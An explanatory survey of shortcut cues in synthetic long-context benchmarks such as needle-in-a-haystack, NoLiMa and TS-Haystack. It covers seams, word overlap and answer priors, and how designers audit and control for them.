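# Shortcut cues in synthetic long-context benchmarks and how designers control for them

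## What synthetic long-context benchmarks measure and what counts as a shortcut

A long-context benchmark is a set of test questions about very long inputs, such as a book, hours of video or a day of sensor readings. In a synthetic benchmark, designers build each input by hiding a small piece of known evidence (the needle) in a long stretch of ordinary material (the haystack). They then ask a language model a question that it should be able to answer only by using the needle, and take a correct answer to mean that the model found the needle and understood it. But a clumsy edit around the needle, or a benchmark where most answers are "yes", lets a model score well while ignoring the evidence. The score alone doesn't show whether the model used the needle.

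### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Many of these benchmarks descend from Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack*, a code repository from November 2023. According to its package page, the tester puts a random fact in a long text, has the model retrieve it, and repeats this over many text lengths and positions. In the best-known version, the haystack was Paul Graham's essays about startups. The needle, which the newsletter AI Sidequest reproduces in *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The model had to say what the best thing to do in San Francisco is.

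The slides with the first results, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show a grid of GPT-4's scores at 15 positions and 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). At large lengths, GPT-4's recall began to decline when the inserted fact, or needle, was between 10% and 50% of the way through the text. A second grid, 35 by 35, shows Anthropic's Claude 2.1 getting steadily worse as the text grew towards 200,000 tokens. AI Sidequest reports Anthropic's reply that Claude 2.1 was less likely to answer from a sentence that looked out of place, and did better when the needle fit the text. If that is right, the score partly reflected how out of place the needle looked, which lowered Claude 2.1's score but could raise the score of a model without this tendency.

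The original test is now too easy to separate good models. Chroma's *Context Rot* notes that recent models score almost perfectly on it. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had already shown a gap between this test and harder ones. It tested 17 models on a wider set of synthetic tasks: finding several needles at once, tracing chains of variables and counting words. Nearly all the models had scored almost perfectly on the simple test and all advertised at least 32,000 tokens of context, but only half still performed acceptably on the harder tasks at that length.

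Designers still build synthetic samples because they are easy to lengthen and come with known answers. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* that a natural task is hard to lengthen, whereas a synthetic one can easily be extended with filler whenever models improve. The designer also puts the answer in the text, so nobody has to read 100,000 tokens to write an answer key. Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples per task at each of six lengths. They add that artificial content gives a model less opportunity to answer from what it already knows. Synthetic samples are less natural, according to Goldman and colleagues, and most of the trouble with shortcuts comes from that.

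### What counts as a shortcut cue

A shortcut cue is a feature of the sample or the question, other than the intended evidence, from which a predictor can beat chance. Write $X$ for the haystack with its needle, $q$ for the question, $y$ for the correct answer and $K$ for the number of possible answers. A feature $\phi(X,q)$ that leaves out the intended evidence is a shortcut cue if some predictor $g$ achieves

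$$P\big[g(\phi(X,q)) = y\big] > \frac{1}{K},$$

where the probability runs over the samples that the benchmark's generator produces. (For answers that are time intervals, chance needs a geometric calculation in place of $1/K$.) The feature can be as crude as a jump in the signal. It can even be empty: if 70% of the answers are "yes", a predictor that looks at nothing and always returns "yes" beats the 50% that guessing would give.

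A task's difficulty is separate from whether it has shortcuts. Goldman and colleagues describe difficulty along two axes, dispersion (how hard the necessary information is to find) and scope (how much of it there is). Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, list context length, distractors, the amount of computation and the share of the text that a model must examine, among others. One of their experiments isolates the share of text examined. In a long list, they hid a single run of words that met certain conditions, then asked either for any such run or for all of them. The correct answer was the same, but most models lost considerable accuracy when asked for all runs. This difficulty is legitimate, because the model has to rule out the rest of the list. When they build haystacks from real documents, Jain and Velingker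 also control for shortcuts by discarding any document with a feature that would make the task trivial, such as a long alphabetical run already in the text.

Contamination is a separate problem from shortcut cues. Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, use "evaluation leakage" for the case where a model has seen test material during training, and "short-circuiting" for answering from stored knowledge or other shortcuts instead of doing the task. Testing on fresh samples from the same generator can distinguish a leaked test item from a cue. Memorized answers no longer help on the new samples, but a cue still does, because the generator produces it regardless of the model's training history.

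The usual defence against contamination is a random needle. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) replaces the original needle with a random identifier because most of the models it tests came out after the original test and could have seen it. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) hides a passphrase of five random characters in public-domain books, so a model cannot know the passphrase even though it may well know the book. Random needles do not remove the shortcut, however, because a model can still find a sentence announcing a secret passphrase in an old book by what *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) calls its "clear irrelevance to the rest of the passage".

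Researchers had already found this problem in reading-comprehension datasets, where a model answers questions about a short passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on the passage alone or the question alone. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of artificial stories and puzzles, the passage-only models got more than half the answers right. Hengle and colleagues later built their benchmark from bAbI stories, which they padded to as much as 128,000 tokens. They argue that tasks of non-trivial difficulty keep models from relying on superficial patterns, but difficulty alone doesn't prevent this, because the answer to a hard question is still easy to guess when some answers are much more common than others.

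### Four cues in one invented sample

Suppose the haystack is a long diary of one quiet day at home, with hundreds of entries about reading, dozing and sitting by the window. The question is whether the writer went running straight after a walk. In the samples where the answer is "yes", the designer pastes in two consecutive entries from someone else's diary, one about a walk to the park and one about running two laps of it. In the samples where the answer is "no", the designer pastes in nothing.

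The first cues come from insertion and wording. The pasted entries give times as "3.15 pm", while the rest of the diary uses "15:15". A ten-line program that looks for mixed time formats would answer correctly while ignoring what the entries say about running. The words of the question are also a cue if "walk" and "running" occur nowhere else in the diary. A model that only matches words would find the right entries, but it would answer "yes" even if they described a decision not to go.

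Even if the designer fixes the time format and rephrases the question, the needle still describes exertion in a day of rest, which is a regime mismatch. A model that detects only that something energetic happened will answer correctly, and it would have given the same answer if the pasted entries had been about swimming.

A transition prior is an expectation about which events usually follow others. In real diaries, a walk to the park may often precede a run, so a model that finds the run but misses the walk can guess the walk. Inserting a natural pair of entries preserves this regularity, whereas pairing entries at random would break it.

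A model can also exploit the answer prior without reading the diary. If 70 of every 100 questions in the benchmark have the answer "yes", a model that has learned this can score 70% by always answering "yes".

All four cues point to the correct answer here, so one right answer gives no hint of which route the model took.

### TS-Haystack

One benchmark, *TS-Haystack* (Zumarraga, Kaar and colleagues, 2026), had to deal with all four. It adapts the needle-in-a-haystack idea to time series, which here are sequences of sensor readings. It tests time-series language models, which take a signal and a written question and answer in words. The recordings come from four public datasets that experts or separate meters had already labelled.

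| Dataset | Signal | Source recordings | Sampling rate | Context lengths | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture24 | Wrist accelerometer, 3 channels | 151 people, about 24 h each | 100 per second | 100 s to 2 h | Insertion |
| Sleep PSG | Overnight sleep study, 13 channels | 994 people, one night each | 100 per second | 100 s to 9 h | Natural segments |
| LTAF | Heart recording (ECG), 2 leads | 84 recordings, about 24 h each | 128 per second | 100 s to 2 h | Natural segments |
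| UK-DALE | Household mains power, 1 channel | 3 homes, 287 weeks in all | One every 6 s | 15 min to 24 h | Insertion |

A recording's duration is a poor guide to its number of readings here. A full day of household power data has about 14,400 readings, while two hours of a sleep study have 720,000 per channel.

Zumarraga and colleagues ask ten kinds of question about these recordings. For each combination of dataset, task and length they use, they generate about 1,000 samples for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing.

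| Task | What the model must work out | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether a named activity occurs | Yes or no |
| Localization | When it occurs | Time interval |
| Counting | How many separate bouts of it there are | Number |
| Ordering | Whether one activity came before another | Yes or no |
| State Query | The broader state surrounding a brief event | Label |
| Antecedent | What came immediately before a given activity | Label |
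| Comparison | The longest or shortest period with or without an activity | Time interval |
| Multi-Hop | When the first, second or third bout occurred before or after another event | Time interval |
| Anomaly Detection | Whether anything anomalous occurs | Yes or no |
| Anomaly Localization | Whether it does, and when | Time interval or "no" |

A label, number or yes/no answer must match exactly. A time interval counts as correct if its overlap with the true interval is at least a quarter of the total time the two cover.

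Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the question. In the accelerometer data, an anomaly is by definition a bout from a regime that doesn't match the background, such as vigorous movement in a sedentary recording. That mismatch is the evidence a model should use in the Anomaly Detection task, but relying on it in the Existence task would be a shortcut.

The benchmark has two construction protocols. For the accelerometer and household-power data, Zumarraga and colleagues use semi-synthetic insertion. They pick a background window, usually one without the target activity or appliance, and insert one or more real labelled bouts from elsewhere in the dataset at chosen positions, which fixes the answer. In the accelerometer data, the bout comes from a different person and replaces the stretch of background at that position. They adjust its average level and blend it in gradually at both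 edges. In the power data, they add the appliance's metered consumption to the household total. This needs no blending because a home's total is the sum of its appliances' consumption.

Insertion makes sense only when a bout keeps its meaning in new surroundings. The meaning of sleep stages and heart rhythms depends on their surroundings, so for the sleep and heart-rhythm datasets Zumarraga and colleagues use natural-segment sampling instead. They cut an unmodified window out of one recording, clip its existing labels to the window, and write the question from those labels.

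Each protocol avoids some cues but allows others. A natural segment has no seam and no foreign needle, but it keeps the recording's habitual sequences and its imbalance between common and rare states. Zumarraga and colleagues prefer insertion where they can use it because of these two problems. Insertion lets them set the order and number of events, but they then have to watch for seams and mismatched regimes.

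The experimenters compare the scores with two reference points. The lower one is a content-blind baseline, which estimates the score from guessing. For the upper one, called an oracle, they give GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the true labels as a list of events with times and have it answer the question from the list. The oracle doesn't have to interpret the signal, so a high oracle score means that the labels contain the answer and that the question makes sense. It is not evidence against shortcuts, because a sample that can be answered from its labels may also be answerable from a visible splice.

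Five systems fall between these bounds. Four are single-pass models, which process the whole signal at once before answering. ChatTime turns each reading into its own token and ChatTS encodes short patches of the signal, so their inputs grow with the length of the recording. ITFormer and OpenTSLM-Flamingo compress a recording of any length into a fixed number of vectors (64 for Flamingo), which saves memory but may lose detail. All four use Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and train on the benchmark's training samples, jointly across tasks and lengths within each dataset.

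The fifth, ARTS (Agentic Retrieval for Time-Series), is Zumarraga and colleagues' own design. A specialized classifier first predicts a label for each short, non-overlapping window of the recording to produce a timeline. GPT-5.4 receives the timeline and the question, but never the raw signal, and may call the classifier up to 15 more times on specific parts of the recording before it answers.

A model that trains on thousands of samples from a generator can learn shortcuts from whatever regularities the generator leaves behind, including how often each answer is correct. GPT-5.4 is used off the shelf, so it can't learn them this way. ARTS as a whole has more exposure, because its classifiers train on the source datasets and the household-power classifier is then trained further on the benchmark's own samples, including the inserted needles.

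## Detecting that something was inserted

An inserted passage seldom matches its surroundings perfectly. In text, the topic may change for one sentence, or the tone or date format may differ. In a sensor recording, the average level may jump, or the fluctuations may suddenly grow. A seam is the boundary between inserted material and the original haystack. A model that can find seams, or the inserted material between them, can often skip part of the task.

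How much of the work a model can skip by spotting an insertion depends on the question. In a plain retrieval test, if only one sentence looks foreign, the model barely needs the question to choose it. In a yes/no test like the diary example, finding a seam gives the whole answer. Counting questions can be just as vulnerable. For the Counting task in TS-Haystack's accelerometer data, Zumarraga and colleagues insert one to five bouts of the queried activity into a recording that otherwise lacks it. A program could get the right number by counting inserted segments, even if it couldn't tell walking from sleep. The Ordering task is safer because they insert both activities in random order, so the seams show where to look but not which activity came first.

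### A haystack made of biographies

The most thorough remedy in text is to make the haystack out of the same material as the needle. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with LongBioBench, a benchmark whose haystacks are invented biographies. For each fictional person, a generator draws six attributes, such as a birthdate or a hobby, from fixed lists and puts them into human-written sentence templates. The needle is one more biography from the same generator. In the standard version, every sentence contains the person's full name and one plain fact, for instance that Andrew Xavier Jimenez collects radio-controlled models. The task is to give one attribute of one person.

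The needle matches the surrounding text in topic, style and format, so a model has to use the question to find it. The question does contain the person's name, which is a different kind of cue. In harder versions, Yang and colleagues vary the templates, or rewrite each biography as a self-introduction so that the model has to work out who "I" is.

LongBioBench's designers also check that the questions are neither too hard nor answerable from memory. Almost all the models they test are near-perfect at 2,000 tokens, except on one task that they made hard on purpose. Two models failed when given only the questions. Across 12 models, LongBioBench scores correlate at 0.853 with scores on HELMET, a benchmark of more realistic tasks. The correlation is mildly reassuring given how uniform the haystack is, though strong models tend to do well on most benchmarks.

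To measure how much an incoherent context helps a model, Yang and colleagues kept the biographies needed to answer a question but replaced the others with Paul Graham's essays, the filler text in the original needle-in-a-haystack test. They tested Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B-1M, a small open model that accepts up to a million tokens, on both versions. When the model had to retrieve one fact, it scored 7.9% lower among biographies than among essays. On harder tasks that required more facts, the gap grew to 28.3% and then 88.9%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models use incoherence as a shortcut when a task gets hard.

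The gap is large, but the experiment doesn't isolate incoherence. Replacing the biographies with essays makes the needle conspicuous, but it also removes every competing biography. A question about someone's hobby then has perhaps one sentence about a hobby to match, instead of hundreds. Yang and colleagues' test of distractor density shows that this competition lowers scores by itself. A cleaner experiment would keep competition fixed and vary only how well the needle fits the surrounding text.

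The gap also widens partly because a question that asks for several facts is scored as correct only if the model gets all of them. Suppose a model always finds a fact among essays but finds it 92% of the time among biographies. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting all $k$ facts right among biographies is $0.92^k$. The gap is then 8 points for one fact, 15 for two and 57 for ten, even though the model relies on incoherence to the same extent each time. The growth in the gap from 7.9% to 88.9% is therefore weak evidence that models rely more on the shortcut as tasks get harder.

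Many synthetic tests, including RULER, use numbers as needles, which also makes the needles differ from the surrounding prose. Yang and colleagues noticed that some models did better at calculating the age difference between two people than at retrieving two attributes, although the calculation also requires two retrievals. When they split the retrieval scores by attribute, they found that three models (InternLM-8B, Prolong-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) were best at retrieving birthdates. The million-token version of Qwen2.5-7B retrieved all the attributes about equally well. A test with numerical needles would therefore overstate some models' retrieval ability more than others'.

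This seems to be because some models are better at extracting digits than words. The numbers probably don't help by looking out of place, since every biography has a birthdate and digits therefore don't distinguish the needle from the rest of the haystack. A number in the middle of an essay could both stand out and be easier to extract, and the LongBioBench results can't separate the two effects.

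### Needles that blend in and haystacks that don't flow

Chroma varied the fit between needle and haystack more directly. The company sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything, and it stands to gain from evidence that models handle long inputs badly. But it has published the code for its experiments, and some of its results don't fit any simple explanation.

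The experimenters used two haystacks, Paul Graham's essays and a collection of research papers. For each, they wrote a question on one of its common topics and eight needles that answer it. The essay question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the other was about software for ranking search results. They checked that the haystack held no other answer, then placed both sets of needles in both haystacks. To measure how well a needle fits a haystack, they used embedding models, which give passages with similar meanings nearby vectors. A needle's score is its average cosine similarity to the five most similar chunks of the haystack.

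| Haystack | Similarity of essay needles | Similarity of research needles | Needles that models retrieved better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.529 | 0.368 | Research needles, by a clear margin |
| Research papers | 0.394 | 0.654 | Almost no difference |

The first row shows the result expected if conspicuous needles are easier to find, but the second does not. In the second row, the essay needles are foreign to the research papers around them, and the difference in similarity is larger than in the first (0.26 against 0.16), yet they had almost no advantage.

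One explanation is that the research needles were easier to find regardless of the surrounding text. They would then have two advantages among essays, being easy and standing out, while among research papers the disadvantage of blending in could cancel the advantage of being easy. Chroma's other measurements offer some support for this. The research needles were somewhat closer in meaning to their question than the essay needles were to theirs, and models generally did better with such needles as the text got longer. But the explanation is a guess, and Chroma warns that two topics are too few for a general conclusion.

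In a second experiment, Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences at random, which preserved its overall topic but destroyed the flow of its argument. All 18 models did better on the shuffled text, even though a needle should be easier to notice when it interrupts a well-organized essay than when it sits among sentences in random order. Chroma has no firm explanation for this result.

That result is evidence against models relying on one kind of seam, the break in a line of thought. It isn't evidence against the others, because shuffling an essay preserves its vocabulary, topic and style, and a sentence about something else still differs in all three. The literature also uses "coherence" in two senses. Yang and colleagues call a context incoherent when the needle doesn't belong with its haystack, while a shuffled haystack is incoherent throughout. Models did better in both cases, but probably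 for different reasons.

Experiments with damaged text need a further control. If an experimenter fragments the haystack but leaves the needle intact, the needle becomes the only readable sentence, and damage meant to make the test harder makes the answer easier to find. *Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) therefore fragments the needles as much as the surrounding text. This removes intactness as a cue, although a fragmented needle could still stand out if its topic differs from that of the haystack.

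### Added text and removed text

If models found seams by noticing that neighbouring passages don't belong together, they should also notice where a passage is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench* with poems, number sequences and code changes. They removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from each document, gave the model both the original and the shortened version, and asked it to list what was missing. A simple program could do this by comparing the two versions line by line.

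For comparison, AbsenceBench also inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into poems and code, at the same rate as it removed lines, and asked three models to find them. Models were graded by F1 score, which is high only if a model lists most of the right lines and few wrong ones. On poetry, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5% on added lines, but 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8% on removed lines. On code, all three scored at least 86.2% on additions, and none scored above 36% on removals. The average drop from additions to removals was 56.9%.

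Removing text leaves a break but adds no foreign material. The results suggest that models easily detect foreign material and that a break alone helps them much less. But the comparison is uneven, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in computer code about as much as any needle could. Adding a line from another poem by the same poet would have been a fairer counterpart to removing a line.

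Fu and colleagues then came closer to isolating the effect of a visible mark by using the same documents with the same lines missing, but putting a placeholder in each gap. With the placeholder "missing line", average scores over all three kinds of document rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of ten underscores, which has no such meaning, helped Claude nearly as much and the other two models somewhat less.

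They suggest that this has to do with attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input. Attention works on tokens that are present, so a model has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Whatever the mechanism, the placeholders raised the scores without changing which lines the models had to find. An accidental mark around a needle, such as a stray line break or an unusual quotation mark, might do the same in other benchmarks.

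### Smoothing the seam in a sensor recording

An unprocessed splice in a signal would often be obvious. A wrist accelerometer measures gravity as well as movement, and how gravity divides among its three channels depends on the angle at which the person wears it. Pasting a bout of walking from one person into another person's recording can therefore cause a jump in every channel where the bout starts and ends.

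Zumarraga and colleagues remove the jump in two steps. The first is a mean shift, which they apply to each channel separately:

$$x' = x_{\text{needle}} - \mu_{\text{needle}} + \mu_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{needle}}$ is the channel's average over the needle and $\mu_{\text{target}}$ is its average for the background. If a channel averages 0.2 g in the needle and 0.9 g in the background (1 g being the pull of gravity), every needle reading in that channel goes up by 0.7 g, while the shape and size of the movements stay the same.

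The second step is cosine blending. Over the first $w$ readings of the needle, the signal changes gradually from background to needle. The needle's weight at reading $t$ is

$$\alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi t}{w}\right),$$

and the background has the remaining weight, $1-\alpha(t)$. The needle's weight is 0 at the start, about 15% a quarter of the way through, 50% at the midpoint and 100% at the end. The curve is flat at both ends, so the transition has no sharp corner. At the far edge of the needle, the same blend runs in reverse.

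These steps deal with differences in level but can leave other traces. Wearing a device at a different angle rotates its axes, and adding a constant to each channel doesn't undo a rotation. The averages will match, but one person's arm swing may appear mostly in the first channel and another's in the second. The shift also gives the needle the background's average posture, which may remove useful evidence for still activities such as standing.

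The blend has a side effect of its own. Suppose that the needle and the background fluctuate independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the mixture is then

$$\big[\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\big]\,\sigma^2,$$

which falls to half of $\sigma^2$ at the midpoint, where $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A smooth blend can therefore put a brief lull at each edge of the needle. Whether a model could learn to look for these lulls depends on the length of the blend and on how much the signal varies anyway.

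### The classifier audit

To find out whether any trace remains, Zumarraga and colleagues trained a classifier to detect insertions. Half of its examples were untouched stretches of accelerometer data, and the other half contained an inserted bout of the same activity from a different person. Because the activities match, the classifier can't succeed by recognizing, for example, walking in a recording of sleep. If it succeeds, it must have found some trace of the insertion or of the other person.

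The data consisted of 5,000 training windows and 500 test windows, each 2 or 3 seconds long. The classifier was XGBoost, a widely used method that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Its inputs were the raw readings, 600 numbers for a 2-second window and 900 for a 3-second one.

The measure of success was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen window with an insertion a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen window without one, with ties counting half:

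$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{+} = s_{-}).$$

The detection AUC was 0.499 for two-second windows and 0.490 for three-second windows, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zumarraga and colleagues conclude that the insertions are "statistically undetectable".

That is too strong. Even for this classifier, the test leaves some room for a weak trace. With $n$ windows of each kind, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is roughly

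$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}},$$

or about 0.026 for 250 of each. The 95% interval around 0.499 runs from about 0.45 to 0.55. If insertions are equally detectable at both lengths and the two tests are independent, combining them lowers the upper limit to about 0.53. So a strong trace is ruled out, but only one that this classifier could have used.

XGBoost on raw readings is a poor tool for finding the seam left by an insertion. Each split in a decision tree compares a single input with a threshold, for example whether the first channel exceeds 0.4 g at 0.73 seconds. But the insertion can be anywhere in the window, so its trace appears in different inputs from one example to the next. A two-second window has about 190 possible starting positions, and the 2,500 training windows with an insertion provide only about 13 examples of each. The trees have no built-in way to apply a pattern learned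 at one position to another. A convolutional network would be a much better detector because it applies the same small filter at every position. Even a hand-written feature, such as the largest jump between neighbouring readings, would help.

Zumarraga and colleagues also made the audit's needles very short, at 2–8% of the window, which is 0.04 to 0.24 seconds or 4 to 24 readings. After the mean shift and the blend, a needle of four readings can hardly differ from the stretch it replaced. The benchmark's own needles are far longer. In two of the worked examples, bouts of sports last about 16 and 8 seconds, each several times as long as an entire audit window. A needle of that length gives a model enough data to detect that the movements belong to someone else.

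The benchmark's accelerometer samples last from 100 seconds to 2 hours, and it isn't obvious whether the extra length makes an inserted needle easier or harder to detect. A longer recording gives a detector more places to search and more natural jumps to mistake for seams, but also much more of the wearer's ordinary movement to compare the needle with. A result from three seconds of data can't show which effect is stronger at either length.

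The audit's biggest omission is a positive control. Zumarraga and colleagues report no run in which the classifier looked for crude splices, made without the mean shift or the blend. If XGBoost had detected those easily but failed on the smoothed ones, readers could attribute the failure to the smoothing. Without that comparison, an AUC of 0.5 could equally result from good smoothing or from a classifier that can't find seams at all.

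Zumarraga and colleagues acknowledge that a more expressive classifier might do better than chance, and that their result doesn't prove that inserted and natural samples have the same distribution. They attribute this limit partly to "handcrafted features", although the inputs they describe are raw readings. They also note that the audit compares inserted bouts with natural ones of the same activity, and doesn't check whether the insertion preserves every statistic of the background.

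They did not run this audit on the household-power data, where the needle is an appliance's consumption added to the total. They argue that it would be the wrong test there, because a natural recording with the appliance on contains the same kind of event. A kettle causes an abrupt step when it switches on, so the jump at the needle's edge is legitimate evidence.

For the accelerometer data, the trained models' scores are probably better evidence than the audit. These models had up to 40,000 training samples to learn any useful trace from, and finding the inserted segments would have been enough to solve the Counting task. Yet Zumarraga and colleagues report that the three single-pass models that could process the data scored between 15% and 26% on Counting across all four lengths, when guessing would score 20%. The models didn't turn any traces left by the smoothing into correct counts.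 But they may have been too weak to do so, since two of them compress the recording and could lose a seam along with other details.

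## Shared words between the question and the needle

A needle that matches its surroundings perfectly can still be easy to find if the question uses some of the same words. LongBioBench's questions, for example, name the person the needle is about. Literal matching means finding the needle by comparing its characters with those of the question, without interpreting either text.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, built a benchmark to remove this cue. One of their needles is the sentence "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." Two questions could have Yuki as the answer:

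| Question | Words shared with the needle | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Which character lives next to the Semper Opera House? | 7 of 9 | Find the sentence that repeats the question |
| Which character has been to Dresden? | 1 of 6 ("to") | Know that the opera house is in Dresden and infer that a neighbour has been there |

A program that counts shared words would find the needle for the first question. For the second, it would instead pick any sentence that mentioned Dresden. Modarressi and colleagues argue that shared words help language models in a similar way, because the attention mechanism is good at picking up repeated patterns.

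The NoLiMa paper compares benchmarks by the share of the question's tokens that also occur in the relevant text. This share is 0.905 for the original needle-in-a-haystack test, 0.571 for RULER's simple retrieval tasks and 0.069 for NoLiMa. ∞Bench's questions about long documents score about 0.95, but that figure means little because they are compared with the full document, and a long enough document contains almost any question's words somewhere.

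Sensor recordings contain no words, so a question about walking can't share words with the signals in TS-Haystack. It can share them with the timeline that ARTS produces, where GPT-5.4 may just search for the label "walking". That isn't a shortcut for the system as a whole, because the classifier must first recognize walking in the signal.

### Replacing words without removing the match

An earlier benchmark, *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024), also changed the wording of questions, but to stop models from answering from memory. Its annotators picked keywords in a question and its answer, wrote a substitute for each, and made the same replacements throughout the text.

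To measure how much models relied on memory, Yuan and colleagues asked them questions drawn largely from Wikipedia without supplying any text. Yi-6B-200k, a small open model, scored 16.1 out of 100 with the original wording and 6.1 with the replacements. ChatGLM3-6B-32k fell from 12.2 to 5.0. The replacements therefore removed more than half of what these models could score from memory alone.

Replacing words in both the question and the text leaves literal matching intact. If "Dresden" becomes "Lyon" in both, a model can't answer from its memory of the original fact, but a search for "Lyon" still finds the sentence. The replacements can also make the text false. Yuan and colleagues report that some models detect the error and give the common-sense answer instead, and they regard this as a failure to follow the instruction to answer only from the text.

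### How NoLiMa removes the match

Each NoLiMa needle gives one fact about one character, and the question asks for something that follows from it. Some questions depend on world knowledge, like the one about Dresden. Others depend on common sense. For example, if Yuki has been vegan for years, Yuki is the character who cannot eat fish-based meals. These are one-hop questions because they need one association. A two-hop question uses the same needle but needs a second association, such as when it asks who has been to the state of Saxony, where Dresden is.

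The benchmark has 58 question-needle pairs, with needles in two word orders. The haystacks consist of snippets of fewer than 250 tokens from ten books, joined in random order so that models can't rely on having memorized a book. The frequent breaks between snippets should also make the breaks around the needle less noticeable.

A haystack made from real books might mention Dresden by accident, or contain another character who has been there. Modarressi and colleagues filter out both. First, they use an embedding model to compare every word in the haystack with the question's keyword. They inspect the 20 most similar words by hand and delete sentences containing any that are too close. Then they run Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the haystack in chunks of 1,000 characters to flag anything that might answer one of the questions. One of the researchers reviews what it flags, and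 they repeat the process until there is nothing left to remove.

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) later tested directly whether word matching still works. They used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. In a haystack of a million characters, split into 5,671 passages, BM25 had to return 307 passages to cover the needle for every one-hop question. A needle that repeated the question's distinctive words would normally rank near the top. The control therefore works well against simple word matching, at least for the two groups of needles they tested.

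### Scores by length

Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models, placing each needle at 26 positions in each of five haystacks. They compare the results with a base score, which measures how well a model does when the text is short:

$$B = \frac{1}{58}\sum_{i=1}^{58}\ \max_{L \in \{250,\,500,\,1000\}} \bar{a}_i(L).$$

Here $\bar{a}_i(L)$ is the model's average accuracy on pair $i$ in a text of $L$ tokens. For each pair, the base score uses the highest average accuracy among the three short lengths.

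| Model | Advertised context, tokens | Base score | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 99.3% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128,000 | 97.3% | 94.2% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 92.6% | 86.4% | 63.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 87.5% | 85.4% | 61.7% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 76.7% | 65.7% | 31.9% | 14.2% |

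At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models fell below half their base score. The exceptions were GPT-4o and, narrowly, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Letting a model reason before answering helped but didn't fully solve the problem, particularly beyond 16,000 tokens.

Modarressi and colleagues then restored the shared words in two ways. When they asked directly about the fact in the needle, models were accurate again even in long texts. But a direct question also needs no inference, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of shared words. A second version kept the original question but listed several names to choose from, so that the right name occurred in both the question and the needle, and accuracy was high again. The list makes guessing easier, but the model still has to make the association, so this version is better evidence that shared words help models find the needle.

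They also added a sentence that repeated the question's keyword without answering the question, and the models' accuracy fell severely. A model that relied on the question's meaning rather than its wording would have had little reason to be misled.

These scores are from early 2025, and newer models do better. Banerjee and colleagues tested several newer models on part of NoLiMa, using needles about a character who is vegan or lactose intolerant. One of the one-hop questions, for example, is who cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-hop version replaces "fish-based meals" with brandade, a salt cod dish. They measured length in characters, and a million characters is roughly 200,000 to 250,000 tokens.

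| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 100,000 | One-hop, 1 million | Two-hop, 10,000 characters | Two-hop, 100,000 | Two-hop, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | Too long | 88% | 81% | Too long |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 88% | 50% | 63% | 50% | 25% |
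| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | Too long | 88% | 88% | Too long |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash reliably answer the one-hop questions at any length, but Sonnet 4.5 got only 56% of them right at 700,000 characters. Each percentage comes from only 16 cases, so a score of 81% is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 93%.

This part of NoLiMa may also be easier than the full benchmark. GPT-4o did well on this part at 100,000 characters, or 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, but on the full benchmark it scored 81.6% at 16,000 tokens and 69.7% at 32,000. The newer models' scores on this part therefore don't show that those models would solve the full benchmark.

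### Failing to find the needle or failing to make the inference

Removing shared words can make a benchmark test outside knowledge as well as retrieval. Chroma objects that 42 of NoLiMa's 58 question-needle pairs (72.4%) require such knowledge. A model that hasn't learned where the Semper Opera House is will fail a question that depends on that fact even if it finds the needle, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that retrieval failed.

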